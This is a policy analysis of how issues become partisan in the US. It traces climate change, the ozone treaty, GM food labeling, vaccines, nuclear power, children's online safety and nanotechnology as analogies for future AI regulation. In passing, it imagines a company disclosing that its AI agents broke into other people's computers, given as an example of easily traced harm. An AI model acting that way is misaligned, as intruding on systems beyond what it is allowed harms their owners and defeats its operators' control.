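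In Illinois, the first signs of division came with a change of policy tool. A 2019 law, passed with support from both parties, required employers to tell job applicants and get their consent before using AI to analyze their video interviews. Two years later, an amendment required some employers that used AI in hiring to report the race and ethnicity of applicants. A small group of Republicans voted against it, although it included no means of enforcement and another Republican called it just "dipping our toe in the water." The amendment also made racial bias the central problem, so it is hard to tell which change they objected to.

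Colorado's two laws had very different supporters and opponents. In 2021, ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce opposed a bill on discrimination in insurance pricing, including the use of AI. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. No academics testified, and the bill passed on a party-line vote. The next year, legislators temporarily stopped schools and police from acquiring new facial recognition systems. Six academics testified in favor, a police chiefs' association supported a pause, and only two witnesses opposed the bill. It passed with some Republican votes, although it was a stricter kind of regulation than the parties usually agreed on.

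Companies that AI threatens can also bring Republicans to support regulation. In Idaho, the trade group for bail insurers helped draft the bill and testified for it. Releasing defendants before trial without bail reduces the insurers' business, and they had more experience with legislatures than the makers of the new software. The insurers got a Republican legislature to regulate an AI product, which civil rights groups probably could not have done alone.

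Jacobson and colleagues call the choice of policy area "subsystem shopping." A policy subsystem is an area such as education or criminal justice, with its own specialists, interest groups and usual arguments. A new issue like AI could belong to several subsystems, so a bill's sponsors can look for one where the parties fight less. In Colorado, sponsors combined policing with schools. In Idaho, a witness from the American Civil Liberties Union described a lawsuit over the state's use of algorithms in Medicaid decisions, and the testimony helped legislators see the bill as one about government use of AI rather than about crime. This strategy changes what a bill appears to be about, unlike taking the bill to a friendlier committee or court.

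The four explanations are plausible, but the cases can't show how much each one matters. Colorado's two bills differed in their subject, their witnesses, their opponents and the problem they were supposed to solve, and any of these could account for the Republican votes. All of the bills became law, so the research leaves out any bills that failed because of party conflict. None of the bills studied concerned catastrophic risk from frontier models.

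Some of the early agreement may have been shallow. Jacobson and colleagues suggest that Democrats accepted weak rules as a first step toward stronger ones, while Republicans accepted them partly to prevent stronger ones. Such an agreement would last only until someone proposed stronger rules. They also expect AI developers to become better organized lobbyists, which would make it harder to repeat what happened in Idaho and Colorado.

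### Whether leaders or voters move first on AI

If issue evolution is a good guide, congressional votes on AI should split along party lines before public opinion does, and voters should then start to see one party as stricter. In July 2026, about half of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy. That looks more like 1960 than the years after 1964, although people who agree with neither party may still see a clear difference between them. If Saunders is more accurate, a party gap should appear even among voters who don't know where their leaders stand on AI. Some of the 2026 polls already show a gap, but few tested whether people knew the parties' positions.

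Trump's "hoax" post would be a useful test if a pollster had asked the same people about AI testing before and after it. Barber and Pope's experiments suggest that support for testing should have fallen most among Republicans who approve of Trump and know little about politics. Cultural cognition gives less reason to expect a sudden drop, because people's values didn't change that day. It predicts that Republicans with different values, such as defenders of free enterprise and religious critics of technology, would react differently to the same news about AI.

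Lee's explanation doesn't require voters to change their views. Senators could split over a testing bill because of who proposed it, while most voters in both parties continued to support testing. The division could also weaken or reverse under the next president. Jacobson and colleagues' cases suggest that it would vary from bill to bill, so Congress might agree on incident reporting but divide over a new agency to license models.

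How long any division would last also depends on its cause. Republicans who turned against testing because Trump did could support it again if he or a later nominee endorsed it. A division that built up as new voters replaced old ones, the pattern Carmines and Stimson described for race, would take much longer to undo.

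## What happened when climate change became partisan?

In 1997, 52 percent of Democrats and 48 percent of Republicans told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. By March 2026, 82 percent of Democrats and 28 percent of Republicans thought so. Researchers can use three decades of polls and recorded votes to test rival explanations for the change, but nobody can yet do the same for AI.

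### Before the parties divided

Democrats and Republicans in Congress have disagreed about environmental law since at least 1970, but for twenty years the disagreement was moderate. Skocpol (2013), in *Naming the Problem*, measured the gap with scores from the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group that rates members of Congress from 0 to 100 by how often they vote its way. The average Democrat scored 24 points higher than the average Republican in 1970 and 29 points higher in 1990. Voters in the two parties disagreed less, and for most of that period majorities or near-majorities in both parties thought the country spent too little on protecting the environment.

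In 1990, the Republican president George H. W. Bush and a Democratic Congress agreed on a system of tradable pollution permits to reduce acid rain. Two years later, Bush signed the United Nations climate treaty, and the Senate approved it without a recorded vote. The treaty set no binding limits on emissions, so senators took little political risk in supporting it.

In 1997, governments were negotiating the Kyoto Protocol, which would bind industrialized countries to emissions targets. That July, the Senate passed a resolution sponsored by Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Nebraska Republican. The vote was 95 to 0, with five senators not voting (U.S. Senate, *Roll Call Vote 105th Congress*, 1997). The resolution opposed any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy. It also opposed binding the United States to new limits unless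 developing countries took on commitments too (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, *Senate Report 105-54*, 1997). Business, labor and farm groups all backed the resolution, according to *Seizing the High Ground* by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market group opposed to Kyoto.

Some senators who wanted a strong treaty could vote for the resolution because it asked for more countries to take part. But President Bill Clinton's administration signed the protocol in 1998 and never sent it to the Senate, where it had no chance of approval. At the time, voters in the two parties differed by only 4 percentage points on whether warming had begun. Congress still didn't pass a climate law, because senators in both parties had to answer to miners, car workers and farmers.

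### Congress divided before voters did

The gap between the parties in Congress grew quickly after 1990, reaching 63.5 points on the League of Conservation Voters' scale in 2000 and 73.5 points in 2010. The group chooses which votes to count and includes many unrelated to climate, so these numbers aren't directly comparable with poll results. Still, Republican members had moved a long way by 2000, while the gap between Republican and Democratic voters on whether warming had begun was only 12 points in 2001. Carmines and Stimson found the same order for racial desegregation, with politicians moving before voters.

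The table gives the percentage of Democrats (D) and Republicans (R) who held each view in Gallup's polls. The figures through 2016 are from Dunlap, McCright and Yarosh (2016), in *The Political Divide on Climate Change*; those for 2026 are from Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.*

| View | 1997 | 2001 | 2008 | 2016 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The effects of global warming have already begun | D 52, R 48 | D 61, R 49 | D 76, R 42 | D 75, R 41 | D 82, R 28 |
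| Human activities are the main cause | not asked | D 70, R 53 | D 72, R 40 | D 84, R 43 | D 90, R 28 |
| It will seriously threaten me or my way of life | D 31, R 20 | D 38, R 25 | D 49, R 26 | D 56, R 23 | D 68, R 12 |
| The news exaggerates its seriousness | D 27, R 37 | D 20, R 41 | D 17, R 59 | D 12, R 59 | D 3, R 71 |

The second row is a real case of partisan sorting. The share of all adults who thought human activities were the main cause of climate change rose from 61 percent in 2001 to 64 percent in 2026, while the party gap grew from 17 to 62 points.

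The Pew Research Center finds somewhat lower percentages because it offers more answers, including "not sure." In its 2026 survey, about three-quarters of Democrats and 21 percent of Republicans attributed warming to human activity, according to the National Center for Science Education's *The latest Pew Research Center survey on climate change* (2026). The parties are just as far apart on what to do. Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026) reports that 87 percent of Democrats and 31 percent of Republicans told Pew they wanted more federal action, a gap that had not fallen below 51 points in a decade.

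### One bill fails, another passes and is undone

In 2008, both presidential nominees, Barack Obama and John McCain, supported cap-and-trade, in which the government limits total emissions and companies buy and sell permits to emit. McCain had cosponsored two such bills, which won 43 Senate votes in 2003 and 38 in 2005. In June 2009, the House voted 219 to 212 to pass a cap-and-trade bill named for the Democrats Henry Waxman and Edward Markey. Eight Republicans voted for it, and 44 Democrats voted against it, many from places that depended on coal, oil or heavy industry.

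Senators then spent a year on compromises that kept failing. The majority leader, Harry Reid, gave up in July 2010. By then, no version had close to 60 votes, and every Republican senator, including McCain, was opposed.

In August 2022, Democrats passed the Inflation Reduction Act with no Republican votes in either chamber. The Senate vote was 51–50, with Vice President Kamala Harris breaking the tie, and the House vote was 220–207. Democrats used the budget procedure that avoids the filibuster, so the law could offer money but could hardly impose a cap on emissions. Early estimates put its energy and climate provisions at about $370 billion over ten years, mostly in tax credits. The deciding Democrat was Joe Manchin, who held Byrd's old seat in West Virginia.

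Republicans used the same procedure to undo much of it. A budget law passed in July 2025, again by 51–50 in the Senate, ended the tax credits for electric cars that September and set early deadlines for wind and solar projects. In January 2026, Trump ordered the country's withdrawal from the climate treaty that Bush signed in 1992. The next month, the Environmental Protection Agency revoked its 2009 "endangerment finding." That finding, as EnviroNews Nigeria's *Global warming a vital issue in voting decisions* explains, had allowed the federal government to regulate carbon emissions as a pollutant.

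### Organized doubt

The best-known explanation for the division is that industry and its allies funded it. *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, follows a small group of prominent physicists who disputed the evidence on tobacco smoke and acid rain, and later the evidence on warming, often with help from conservative think tanks. Uncertainty about the science gave politicians a respectable reason to wait. Oreskes and Conway thought the physicists cared less about money than about resisting government control of the economy, a concern many had carried over from the Cold War.

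The social scientists Peter Jacques, Riley Dunlap and Mark Freeman tried to measure this activity by collecting 141 English-language books, published between 1972 and 2005, that cast doubt on environmental problems. Skocpol reports that 130 of them came from conservative think tanks or from authors with ties to one. The sociologist Robert Brulle identified 91 organizations in what he called the climate change counter-movement and found that their combined income averaged about $900 million a year between 2003 and 2010. Most of these groups also worked on taxes, health care and other issues, so that figure is not the amount spent on denying climate change, as news reports often said. Brulle told Skocpol that opponents had spent less overall than environmentalists but had more political effect because they put nearly all of their money into politics and public debate.

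This explains the change among politicians better than the change among voters. The books began to multiply around 1990, when Republicans in Congress were turning against environmental laws but most Republican voters were not. So voters can't have been the main pressure on those members, and the obvious alternatives are donors, industry and think tanks. But congressional Republicans were moving right on many other issues in the 1990s, so some of the change would probably have happened without a campaign about climate science.

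The most specific evidence about voters concerns Fox News. Skocpol cites the political scientist Frederick Mayer, who found that Fox ran 39 climate stories in 2006 and 190 in 2007, and that in February 2007 it switched from straightforward reports on climate science to stories that treated it as a hoax. The share of Republicans who said the news exaggerated global warming rose from 52 percent in March 2006 to 59 percent in March 2008, which is consistent with Fox having influenced them. But according to Dunlap and colleagues, the share had already been 59 percent in 2004, so Fox may have strengthened an opinion that many of its viewers already had.

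### Politicians in the news

*Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)* (Tesler, 2017) found that how much political news conservatives took in was perhaps the strongest predictor of their skepticism about climate change, but made no difference to their views on evolution, which many also reject. If conservatives had doubted climate science mainly because it clashed with their values, those who paid little attention to politics should have been about as skeptical as those who followed the news. In the 1990s, before the media covered climate as a fight between the parties, politically attentive conservatives were more likely than liberals to believe scientists about warming. In a national survey experiment, Tesler also found evidence that Americans would be less skeptical if more Republicans in Congress accepted human-caused warming.

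Tesler's comparison with evolution shows that conservatives don't simply learn to distrust all science from the news. It can't show which part of the news mattered, because a conservative who watched a lot of political coverage in 2008 would have heard Republican senators, think-tank experts and Al Gore.

*Party Cues in the News* (Merkley and Stecula, 2020) argued that Gore and other Democrats mattered most in making Republicans skeptical of climate change. Merkley and Stecula combined nearly 200 opinion polls into measures of skepticism, quarterly from 2001 to 2014 and yearly from 1986, and used software to count who appeared in climate news and what they said. Skepticism, including among Republicans, tracked messages from party politicians, especially Democrats. Many Republicans seem to have become doubtful because people they disliked were telling them to worry. Merkley and Stecula also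 tested the effect of party cues in an experiment with 3,000 Americans recruited online. The Breakthrough Institute, an environmental research group often at odds with other environmentalists, makes the same case against the usual story about denial, pointing out that Republicans mostly heard about climate change from their political opponents.

Brulle and two colleagues used a similar method and got a partly different result. They built a quarterly index of public concern from 2002 to 2010 and found that concern fell when Republicans in Congress voted and argued against environmental bills and rose when Democrats warned about warming. Severe weather and news about the science had no significant effect. The two findings are compatible if Democrats' warnings alarmed Democratic voters more than they put off Republicans. The studies also measured different things, concern in this one and skepticism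 in the other.

Neither series fully separates what politicians caused from what they reacted to. *Time to Wake Up* (2021), a text analysis of floor speeches in Congress between 1996 and 2015, found that legislators' attention to climate followed news stories and outside events. Democrats also tended to talk about climate most when a bill was pending, and the bill's opponents were buying advertisements at the same time.

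Gallup's polls give the backlash theory mixed support. Gore was probably most visible between March 2006 and March 2007, when his film *An Inconvenient Truth* came out and won an Academy Award. Over that year, the share of Republicans who worried "a great deal" about warming rose from 19 to 24 percent, although the share who thought the news exaggerated it also rose 4 points. The sharpest one-year drop in Republican belief that warming had begun, from 42 to 32 percent, came between March 2008 and March 2009, as Obama won the presidency and took office. But Democrats also fell 8 points on that question, which a Republican reaction to Obama can't explain. The financial crisis had probably drawn everyone's attention away from climate.

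The gap between the parties was wider among people with college degrees. Dunlap and colleagues found that between 2009 and 2016, 81 percent of Democrats with a degree thought global warming had begun, compared with 64 percent of those without. Among Republicans, the figures were 36 and 35 percent. Educated people are better equipped to follow the science, but they also hear more about where their party stands.

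### Dislike of the remedy

Some people may doubt a problem because they don't want the solution. Duke University's *Denying Problems When We Don’t Like the Solutions* (2014) describes how Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay tested this tendency, which they called solution aversion. Participants read a statement that temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century, along with a proposed remedy. When the remedy was a carbon tax or other regulation, 22 percent of Republicans believed temperatures would rise at least that much, compared with 55 percent when it was free-market innovation in green technology. Democrats gave the same answers either way. In another experiment, people who favored gun control played down the frequency of violent break-ins when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws, so the tendency isn't limited to conservatives.

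Each experiment had between 120 and 188 participants, so there were few Republicans in each group and the 33-point difference is very uncertain. A much larger test of climate messages gives reason to expect a smaller effect. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026, with Campbell and Kay among the coauthors) tested the ten most-cited messaging strategies on 13,544 Americans. Six of the strategies shifted several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, with little difference between the parties.

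Surveys can't easily show whether disbelief in climate change causes Republicans to oppose climate policy. Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018) found that Republicans who believed in climate change were much more likely than other Republicans to support cap-and-trade or a carbon tax, but cautioned that dislike of the policies could be causing the disbelief.

The history suggests that solution aversion, the tendency to deny a problem because one dislikes the remedy, explains Republican opposition at first. In 1997, senators rejected Kyoto's terms while Republican voters still believed in warming about as often as Democrats, so objections to the remedy came before widespread denial of the problem. Solution aversion explains what happened next less well. Cap-and-trade was the market-friendly option, similar to what George H. W. Bush had signed for acid rain, and Republicans should have found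 it easier to accept than direct regulation. Yet they abandoned it within about two years of nominating John McCain, who supported it, for president. The policy had changed very little, and the main difference was that a Democratic president now wanted it.

### A deal without a movement

Skocpol attributed the failure of cap-and-trade to how its supporters organized. The same Congress passed Obama's health care law, which Republicans opposed just as fiercely. Environmental groups and large companies negotiated a detailed blueprint among themselves through a coalition called the U.S. Climate Action Partnership, then lobbied Congress and bought advertisements. Health reformers also bargained with industry, but they paid for organizers across the country who kept pressure on Democrats when the bill was in trouble. In the summer of 2009, activists from the new conservative Tea Party movement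 filled legislators' local meetings, and hardly anyone came to defend a system of emissions permits that few voters understood. Skocpol thought reformers needed a policy with benefits that families could see, such as a payment to every household from the sale of permits.

The comparison with health care is useful but imperfect, because Obama put health care first and Senate Democrats were mostly willing to vote for it, while many from coal and oil states were reluctant to limit carbon at all. A large grassroots campaign might have had little effect on a senator from West Virginia. Even Skocpol calls the failure unsurprising in one respect, given the 60-vote rule and those regional divisions. Grist's *What Theda Skocpol gets right about the cap-and-trade fight* emphasizes the other half of her argument, that the conservative movement had become more radical and had made compromise dangerous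 for Republicans. If so, better organizing by environmentalists could have secured more Democratic votes but few Republican ones.

This evidence suggests that donors and organized interests best explain why Republican politicians moved first, and that party cues best explain why voters followed. Solution aversion helps explain why the doubts appealed to conservatives in particular. Skocpol explains why supporters couldn't overcome the opposition more persuasively than how it arose.

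### What polarization cost and what it gained

Partisanship has made federal climate policy difficult to pass and unstable. Since 1993, Democrats have held the presidency and both chambers of Congress for only six years, and in most of the other years a large climate bill had no path to passage. Presidents used executive power instead, and their successors reversed their policies. Obama's 2015 rule on power plant emissions never took effect, because the Supreme Court suspended it and the first Trump administration repealed it. The country has joined the Paris climate agreement twice and withdrawn from it twice. When rules change every four years, it is hard for a company to plan a power plant that will run for 40 years.

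Polarization also had a benefit for climate policy. According to Gallup, an average of 49 percent of Democrats worried a great deal about global warming from 2009 to 2016, and the average has been 69 percent since 2017. Their voters' concern gave Democratic leaders a strong reason to use scarce Senate time on climate in 2022, and all 50 Democratic senators voted for the resulting bill. Congress never passed anything comparable when the parties were closer together. The less polarized Senate of 1997 voted 95–0 for conditions that the Kyoto Protocol couldn't meet, which makes it hard to argue that polarization prevented a strong bipartisan law.

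The gain was partly temporary, because Congress cut back the Inflation Reduction Act less than three years after passing it. Supporters had hoped that new factories in Republican districts would protect the law, and 21 House Republicans did ask their leaders in 2025 to keep the energy tax credits. Nearly all of them then voted for the bill that cut the credits. But credits for nuclear power, geothermal energy and batteries largely survived, and companies kept what they had already built.

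### How far the comparison with AI holds

A limit on carbon raises the price of fuel and electricity for everyone and threatens the main employer in some towns, which is why so many Democrats voted against Waxman–Markey. A requirement to test frontier AI models should be easier for legislators to support, because it would fall on a handful of companies and no state's economy depends on avoiding such tests. A cap on computing power or a pause in AI development would be closer to a carbon limit, because much of the current growth in investment depends on building data centers.

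The party-line route that worked for climate legislation in 2022 is much less useful for AI, because a duty to test models is hard to include in a budget bill. Subsidies also give recipients a reason to defend them, whereas a testing rule gives very few people such a reason.

Senators objected to the Kyoto Protocol because it would bind the United States and exempt developing countries, above all China. Opponents of AI regulation now make almost the same argument, warning that American companies would slow down while Chinese ones continue. In 1997 the argument united both parties against a treaty, so it could also weaken Democratic support for AI rules.

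AI could divide the parties faster or more slowly than climate change did. The partisan gap on whether warming had begun took eleven years to grow from 4 to 34 points. AI systems change within months, and Congress may have to decide on them before voters associate the issue with a party. But the parties were less hostile to each other when climate change began to divide them, and a new issue might divide them faster today. Delay also does different damage in each case. The climate activist Bill McKibben, replying to Skocpol in Grist's *Beyond baby steps*, wrote that partial measures had helped in health care but that small steps on climate were no longer enough after so much delay. For AI, unless a catastrophe comes first, a modest first law on incident reporting could be valuable because it would give regulators information they need for a stronger one.

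AI's harms are easier to trace than those of climate change. Scientists can estimate how much warming contributed to a flood, but skeptics can always answer that floods happened before. When a company discloses that its AI agents broke into someone else's computers, nobody can blame natural variation. People worried about AI's local effects also don't have to wait decades to see them. In a March survey, 46 percent of adults worried a great deal about the environmental impact of AI data centers, and 44 percent worried that much about climate change, according to UPI (2026).

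But visible harm may not be enough to bring the parties together. Dunlap and colleagues reviewed studies of people who had lived through droughts, floods and heat waves, and found that the experience changed their views of climate change little or not at all, and sometimes made them more skeptical. A serious AI incident could likewise convince one party that the industry needs regulation and the other that a particular company was careless.

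The strongest contrast with climate change seems to be the AI industry's position. Oil and coal companies funded people who denied there was a problem, while leading AI companies have publicly warned about their own products. Those warnings make it harder to claim that the danger is invented, but Trump still called the alarm a "hoax", and skeptics can dismiss the warnings as advertising or as a way to burden smaller rivals. Corporate support also has a poor record. The Climate Action Partnership included some of the country's largest companies, but it did not win over a single Republican senator. AI companies that endorse safety rules in general may also fight the details, and some of their investors already fund campaigns against regulation.

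Expert agreement is weaker on AI than on climate change. By the 2000s, nearly all climate scientists accepted that humans were warming the planet, so opponents had to create the appearance of a dispute. It worked well enough that in 2016 only 47 percent of Republicans thought most scientists believed warming was occurring, compared with 82 percent of Democrats. Opponents of AI regulation can cite real disagreement. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, between 38 and 51 percent, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, so about half or more put the chance lower. This disagreement makes it easier to argue for waiting, but it may not be decisive, since climate science became partisan despite a consensus.

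In the summer of 2026, 58 percent of Republican voters told Annenberg that the government had done too little to regulate AI, almost twice the share who want more federal action on climate. The parties were 22 points apart on the AI question, about as far apart as they were on climate in 2005, but the questions are too different to conclude that AI is following the same path twenty years later.

A more basic weakness of the analogy is that climate change inherited a fight over environmental regulation, with a hostile industry, a well-known agency and decades of party-line votes, while AI has no equivalent. People also compare AI to climate change because it is the most famous technical issue to have divided the parties. Anyone who studied only that case would expect AI to divide them too, without knowing how often similar issues didn't.

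## Why did some other technical risks divide the parties and others not?

Most technical risks never divide Democrats and Republicans. Few people can judge for themselves whether a food preservative or a medical scanner is safe, yet neither party campaigns on such questions. Dan Kahan, who developed the theory of cultural cognition, stressed in the Cultural Cognition Project's *What do polluted & nonpolluted science communication environments look like?* that group conflict over a risk is rare. Climate change is one of the exceptions, and finding out what sets them apart requires comparing it with risks that did not divide the parties.

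### The ozone treaty

In the early 1970s, Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, worked out that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. These gases were common in refrigerators and spray cans. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but many other countries did not, and American producers fought further limits that would bind only them. As late as 1986, a spokesman for DuPont, the largest producer, said there was "no immediate crisis that demands unilateral regulation," according to *This Day in History*.

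The Montreal Protocol of 1987 also bound other countries, requiring industrialized ones to halve their CFC use by the end of the century. Some officials in Ronald Reagan's administration resisted it, and the interior secretary reportedly suggested hats and sunglasses instead, but Reagan backed the treaty. The Senate approved it 83–0 on March 14, 1988 (Voteview's *100th Congress > Senate > Vote 467*), and Reagan praised the unanimous vote in his signing statement (Reagan Library, 1988).

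DuPont changed its position too late to explain this agreement, although people often credit it. NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest* shows that in early March DuPont's chairman refused three senators' request to stop making CFCs. The company reversed itself three weeks later, after the Senate had voted and a scientific panel had reported ozone losses of 1.7 to 3 percent over the Northern Hemisphere. The treaty was probably easy to support because it covered foreign competitors, gave companies years to adapt and left them free to sell substitutes.

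Later Republicans were less united. In 1995, Tom DeLay, a House Republican leader, introduced a bill to repeal the CFC phase-out, but it did not pass, partly because companies had already invested in substitutes. In 2022, the Senate approved an amendment to the treaty to limit hydrofluorocarbons, a class of CFC substitutes that strongly warms the climate. The vote was 69–27, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, and all 27 opponents were Republicans, although American manufacturers supported the amendment. Industry support was evidently not enough to produce another unanimous vote like the one in 1988 once the subject was also climate change.

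### Genetically modified food

Many Americans distrust genetically modified (GM) food, which comes from plants or animals whose DNA scientists have altered. In a 2016 Pew Research Center survey, 39 percent of adults thought GM food was worse for health than other food, and Republicans and Democrats were about equally likely to think so. The National Academies of Sciences had reviewed the evidence that year and found no sign that approved GM crops were less safe to eat than other crops.

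Consumer groups and organic food companies campaigned for labels on genetically modified food, while seed companies and large food manufacturers campaigned against them. In 2012, opponents outspent supporters about five to one and defeated a California ballot measure that won 48.6 percent of the vote. Vermont then passed a labeling law, which took effect in July 2016, and food companies faced the prospect of a different rule in every state. Later that month, Barack Obama signed a federal law that overrode Vermont's. It passed the Senate 63–30 and the House 306–117, with members of both parties on each side.

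The federal law required companies to disclose GM ingredients but let them do it with a code that shoppers had to scan with a phone. The law overrode state labeling laws immediately, but compliance with the national requirement became mandatory only in January 2022, so for more than five years companies had no general duty to label GM food anywhere in the country.

The parties' agreement made it easier to pass a law, but supporters of labels got less from Congress than they had already won in Vermont. A federal AI law could likewise leave supporters of regulation with less than they have now if it immediately overrode California's and New York's frontier AI laws and gave an agency several years to write the national standard.

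### Three vaccines

Hepatitis B and the human papillomavirus (HPV) both spread through sex and can cause cancer. In the 1990s, states added the hepatitis B vaccine to the shots that children need for school, and hardly anyone objected. When the Food and Drug Administration approved an HPV vaccine in 2006, dozens of states considered requiring it too, but nearly all the bills failed. *A Tale of Two Vaccines* (Kahan and Landrum, 2017) blames the way the manufacturer, Merck, introduced the HPV vaccine.

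Merck asked for fast-track approval of its HPV vaccine, which limited the vaccine to girls at first because only cervical cancer was serious enough to justify the speed. Many news stories then described it as a shot for 11-year-old girls against a sexually transmitted disease. Public health boards usually decide which vaccines schools require, but Merck paid for a campaign to get state legislatures to require this one. The campaign worked through Women in Government, a group that religious conservatives associated with sex education and abortion rights. Merck also gave money to Rick Perry, the Republican governor of Texas, who ordered the vaccine for schoolgirls. The Texas legislature overturned his order before anyone was vaccinated under it.

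Merck may have hurried because a rival was about to release its own HPV vaccine. Kahan and Landrum argued that with normal review, the vaccine would have arrived within about three years for both boys and girls, and most parents would have heard about it from a pediatrician they trusted. Groups on the religious right had promised not to oppose approval as long as legislatures didn't make the shot compulsory. In 2015, Rhode Island became only the second state to require the vaccine, and did so through the usual administrative process.

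Experiments support part of this account. People with different values drew further apart on the HPV vaccine after reading balanced information about it. They also divided further when they saw signs of group conflict, such as news reports or fictional advocates who looked like members of opposing camps (Kahan, in *A Risky Science Communication Environment for Vaccines*). But people on both sides gave great weight to public health experts, and the gap closed when both had the same impression of what experts thought.

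The comparison between the HPV and hepatitis B vaccines is weaker evidence than the experiments. Hepatitis B also spreads through blood and from mother to child at birth, and most children now get that vaccine as infants, so parents have less reason to connect it with teenage sex. Merck's girls-only approval, its lobbying and Perry's order also came close together, so it is impossible to tell which did the most damage.

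COVID-19 vaccines divided people by party much more clearly. In June 2021, the health research organization KFF found that 86 percent of Democrats and 52 percent of Republicans had received at least one dose. President Joe Biden didn't announce his vaccine requirement for large employers until September, so the requirement can't have created the gap.

Trump's position can't easily explain the divide over vaccines either. His administration had paid for much of their development, but when he recommended them to a crowd of his supporters in Alabama in August 2021, they booed him. Barber and Pope had found many Republicans willing to follow Trump whether he took a liberal or a conservative position, but the people in their experiment heard only his position. Republicans in 2021, by contrast, had spent a year hearing conservative politicians and broadcasters attack public health restrictions,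 and Trump had often played down the virus. The booing suggests that voters may not follow a party leader who changes direction late.

The division then spread to older vaccines. Pew found that the share of Republicans who thought schools should require the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine fell from 79 percent in 2019 to 57 percent in 2023, while Democrats' views barely changed. In December 2025, advisers chosen by Trump's health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., voted to end the recommendation that all newborns get the hepatitis B vaccine, which was Kahan's example of a vaccine that had avoided politics.

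### Nuclear power

Both parties supported nuclear power in the 1950s. Environmental groups and some scientists turned against it in the late 1960s and 1970s, and the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 made the danger seem real to many people. In their 1980 platform, Democrats promised to retire nuclear plants as alternatives became available, while Republicans wanted more of them. The industry wanted faster licensing and help with costs.

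Politicians have since moved much closer together on nuclear power. Reactors emit almost no carbon dioxide, which gave Democrats worried about climate change a reason to reconsider, and Republicans had never stopped supporting them. In 2024, Congress passed a law to speed up the licensing of new reactors, by votes of 88–2 in the Senate and 393–13 in the House.

The change among voters is less clear. Pew found in 2025 that 69 percent of Republicans and 52 percent of Democrats favored building more nuclear plants. Support had grown substantially in both parties since 2020, but the gap had not clearly shrunk. So the parties in Congress can come to agree on an issue while their voters still differ, at least if the difference is moderate and most voters in both parties take the same position.

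Nuclear power shows that a division between the parties can fade when an old technology helps with a newer problem. But the parties agreed to make nuclear plants easier to build, and agreement on AI could likewise lead to less regulation.

### Children's online safety

Parents whose children had been harmed, along with former employees of social media companies, made children's online safety a national issue. The cause has bipartisan support, but much of the technology industry opposes it. The Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) would give platforms a "duty of care," a legal duty to take reasonable steps to prevent certain harms to minors. The Senate voted 91–3 for the bill in July 2024, but the House never voted on it.

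The House passed its own bill, the KIDS Act, by 267–117 in June 2026. It would require parental controls for AI chatbots and "reasonable policies" against harms such as sexual exploitation and drug sales, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). Democrats on the House committee had opposed an earlier version in March. The final version addressed one of the main objections by letting states pass stricter laws. The committee's senior Democrat then supported it.

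A Senate committee unanimously approved a new version of KOSA in August (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). It advanced three other bills the same day, and together the four dealt with addictive design and AI chatbots (Law360, *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*). Several senators called the House package "toothless." Free speech groups objected to both the Senate and House approaches, arguing that the government should not redesign places where people speak and that platforms would end up checking everyone's age.

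Just before the midterm recess, Richard Blumenthal asked the Senate to pass KOSA by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked it. The Senate could still have held an ordinary vote, and KOSA would very likely have passed if it still had anything like its 2024 support. But the Senate's leaders would have had to spend floor time on a bill that the House had no intention of passing. Members of each chamber called KOSA's duty of care a red line, according to Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026).

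By mid-November 2026, neither KOSA nor the KIDS Act had become law. *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026) reported that supporters hoped to use the annual defense bill to pass a separate measure letting more victims of child sexual exploitation sue platforms. The Senate had passed a bill allowing lawsuits over sexual deepfakes in January, but the House had not taken it up. The parties had agreed for several years that children needed more protection, but Congress had passed little to that end apart from the Take It Down Act of 2025, and the most important disagreement was between the House and the Senate.

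### A division that never came

Kahan and his colleagues ran their nanotechnology experiment in December 2006. Earlier polls had found that the few people who knew about the technology mostly liked it, so some researchers expected support to grow as others learned more. Braman, Kahan and colleagues (2008) suspected in *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* that people who already liked technology were more likely to have read about nanotechnology.

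The study randomly assigned about 1,850 people to two groups. Roughly 1,500 got only a two-sentence definition. The other 350 also read a paragraph on benefits, such as better medical treatments and cheaper energy, and another on risks, such as harm from inhaled particles and invisible monitoring devices. Everyone then judged whether the benefits outweighed the risks.

The information led people who valued individualism and hierarchy to give more weight to nanotechnology's benefits, and people who valued equality and community to give more weight to its risks. It did not make people more favorable overall. The experiment, published as *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009), was too small to measure this effect well. The 350 people who read the information were divided among four combinations of values, with an average of fewer than 90 in each.

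John Gastil, who worked on a survey about nanotechnology, thought attitudes might divide as the technology became better known, the way they had over nuclear power and climate change (Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies' *Survey Finds Emotional Reactions to Nanotechnology*). But nanotechnology never became a public dispute between the parties. The Scientist described a study in which a panel was interviewed over 32 months and their views changed little. The participants understood that the risks were uncertain, but this hardly frightened them.

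Gastil's forecast depended on nanotechnology getting more attention, and it never got much. There was no famous accident, and no president made nanotechnology a cause. The experiment showed how people might react to a debate that most Americans never heard. A similar debate about AI is already under way, so the experiment may be a better guide to AI than it was to nanotechnology.

### What the cases have in common

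The HPV vaccine, COVID-19 vaccines and nuclear power divided the public along party or cultural lines. The other five issues in the table did not, at least for many years.

| Issue | Early champions of action | Main remedy | What industry wanted | Visibility of the harm | Did party leaders take opposite sides? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
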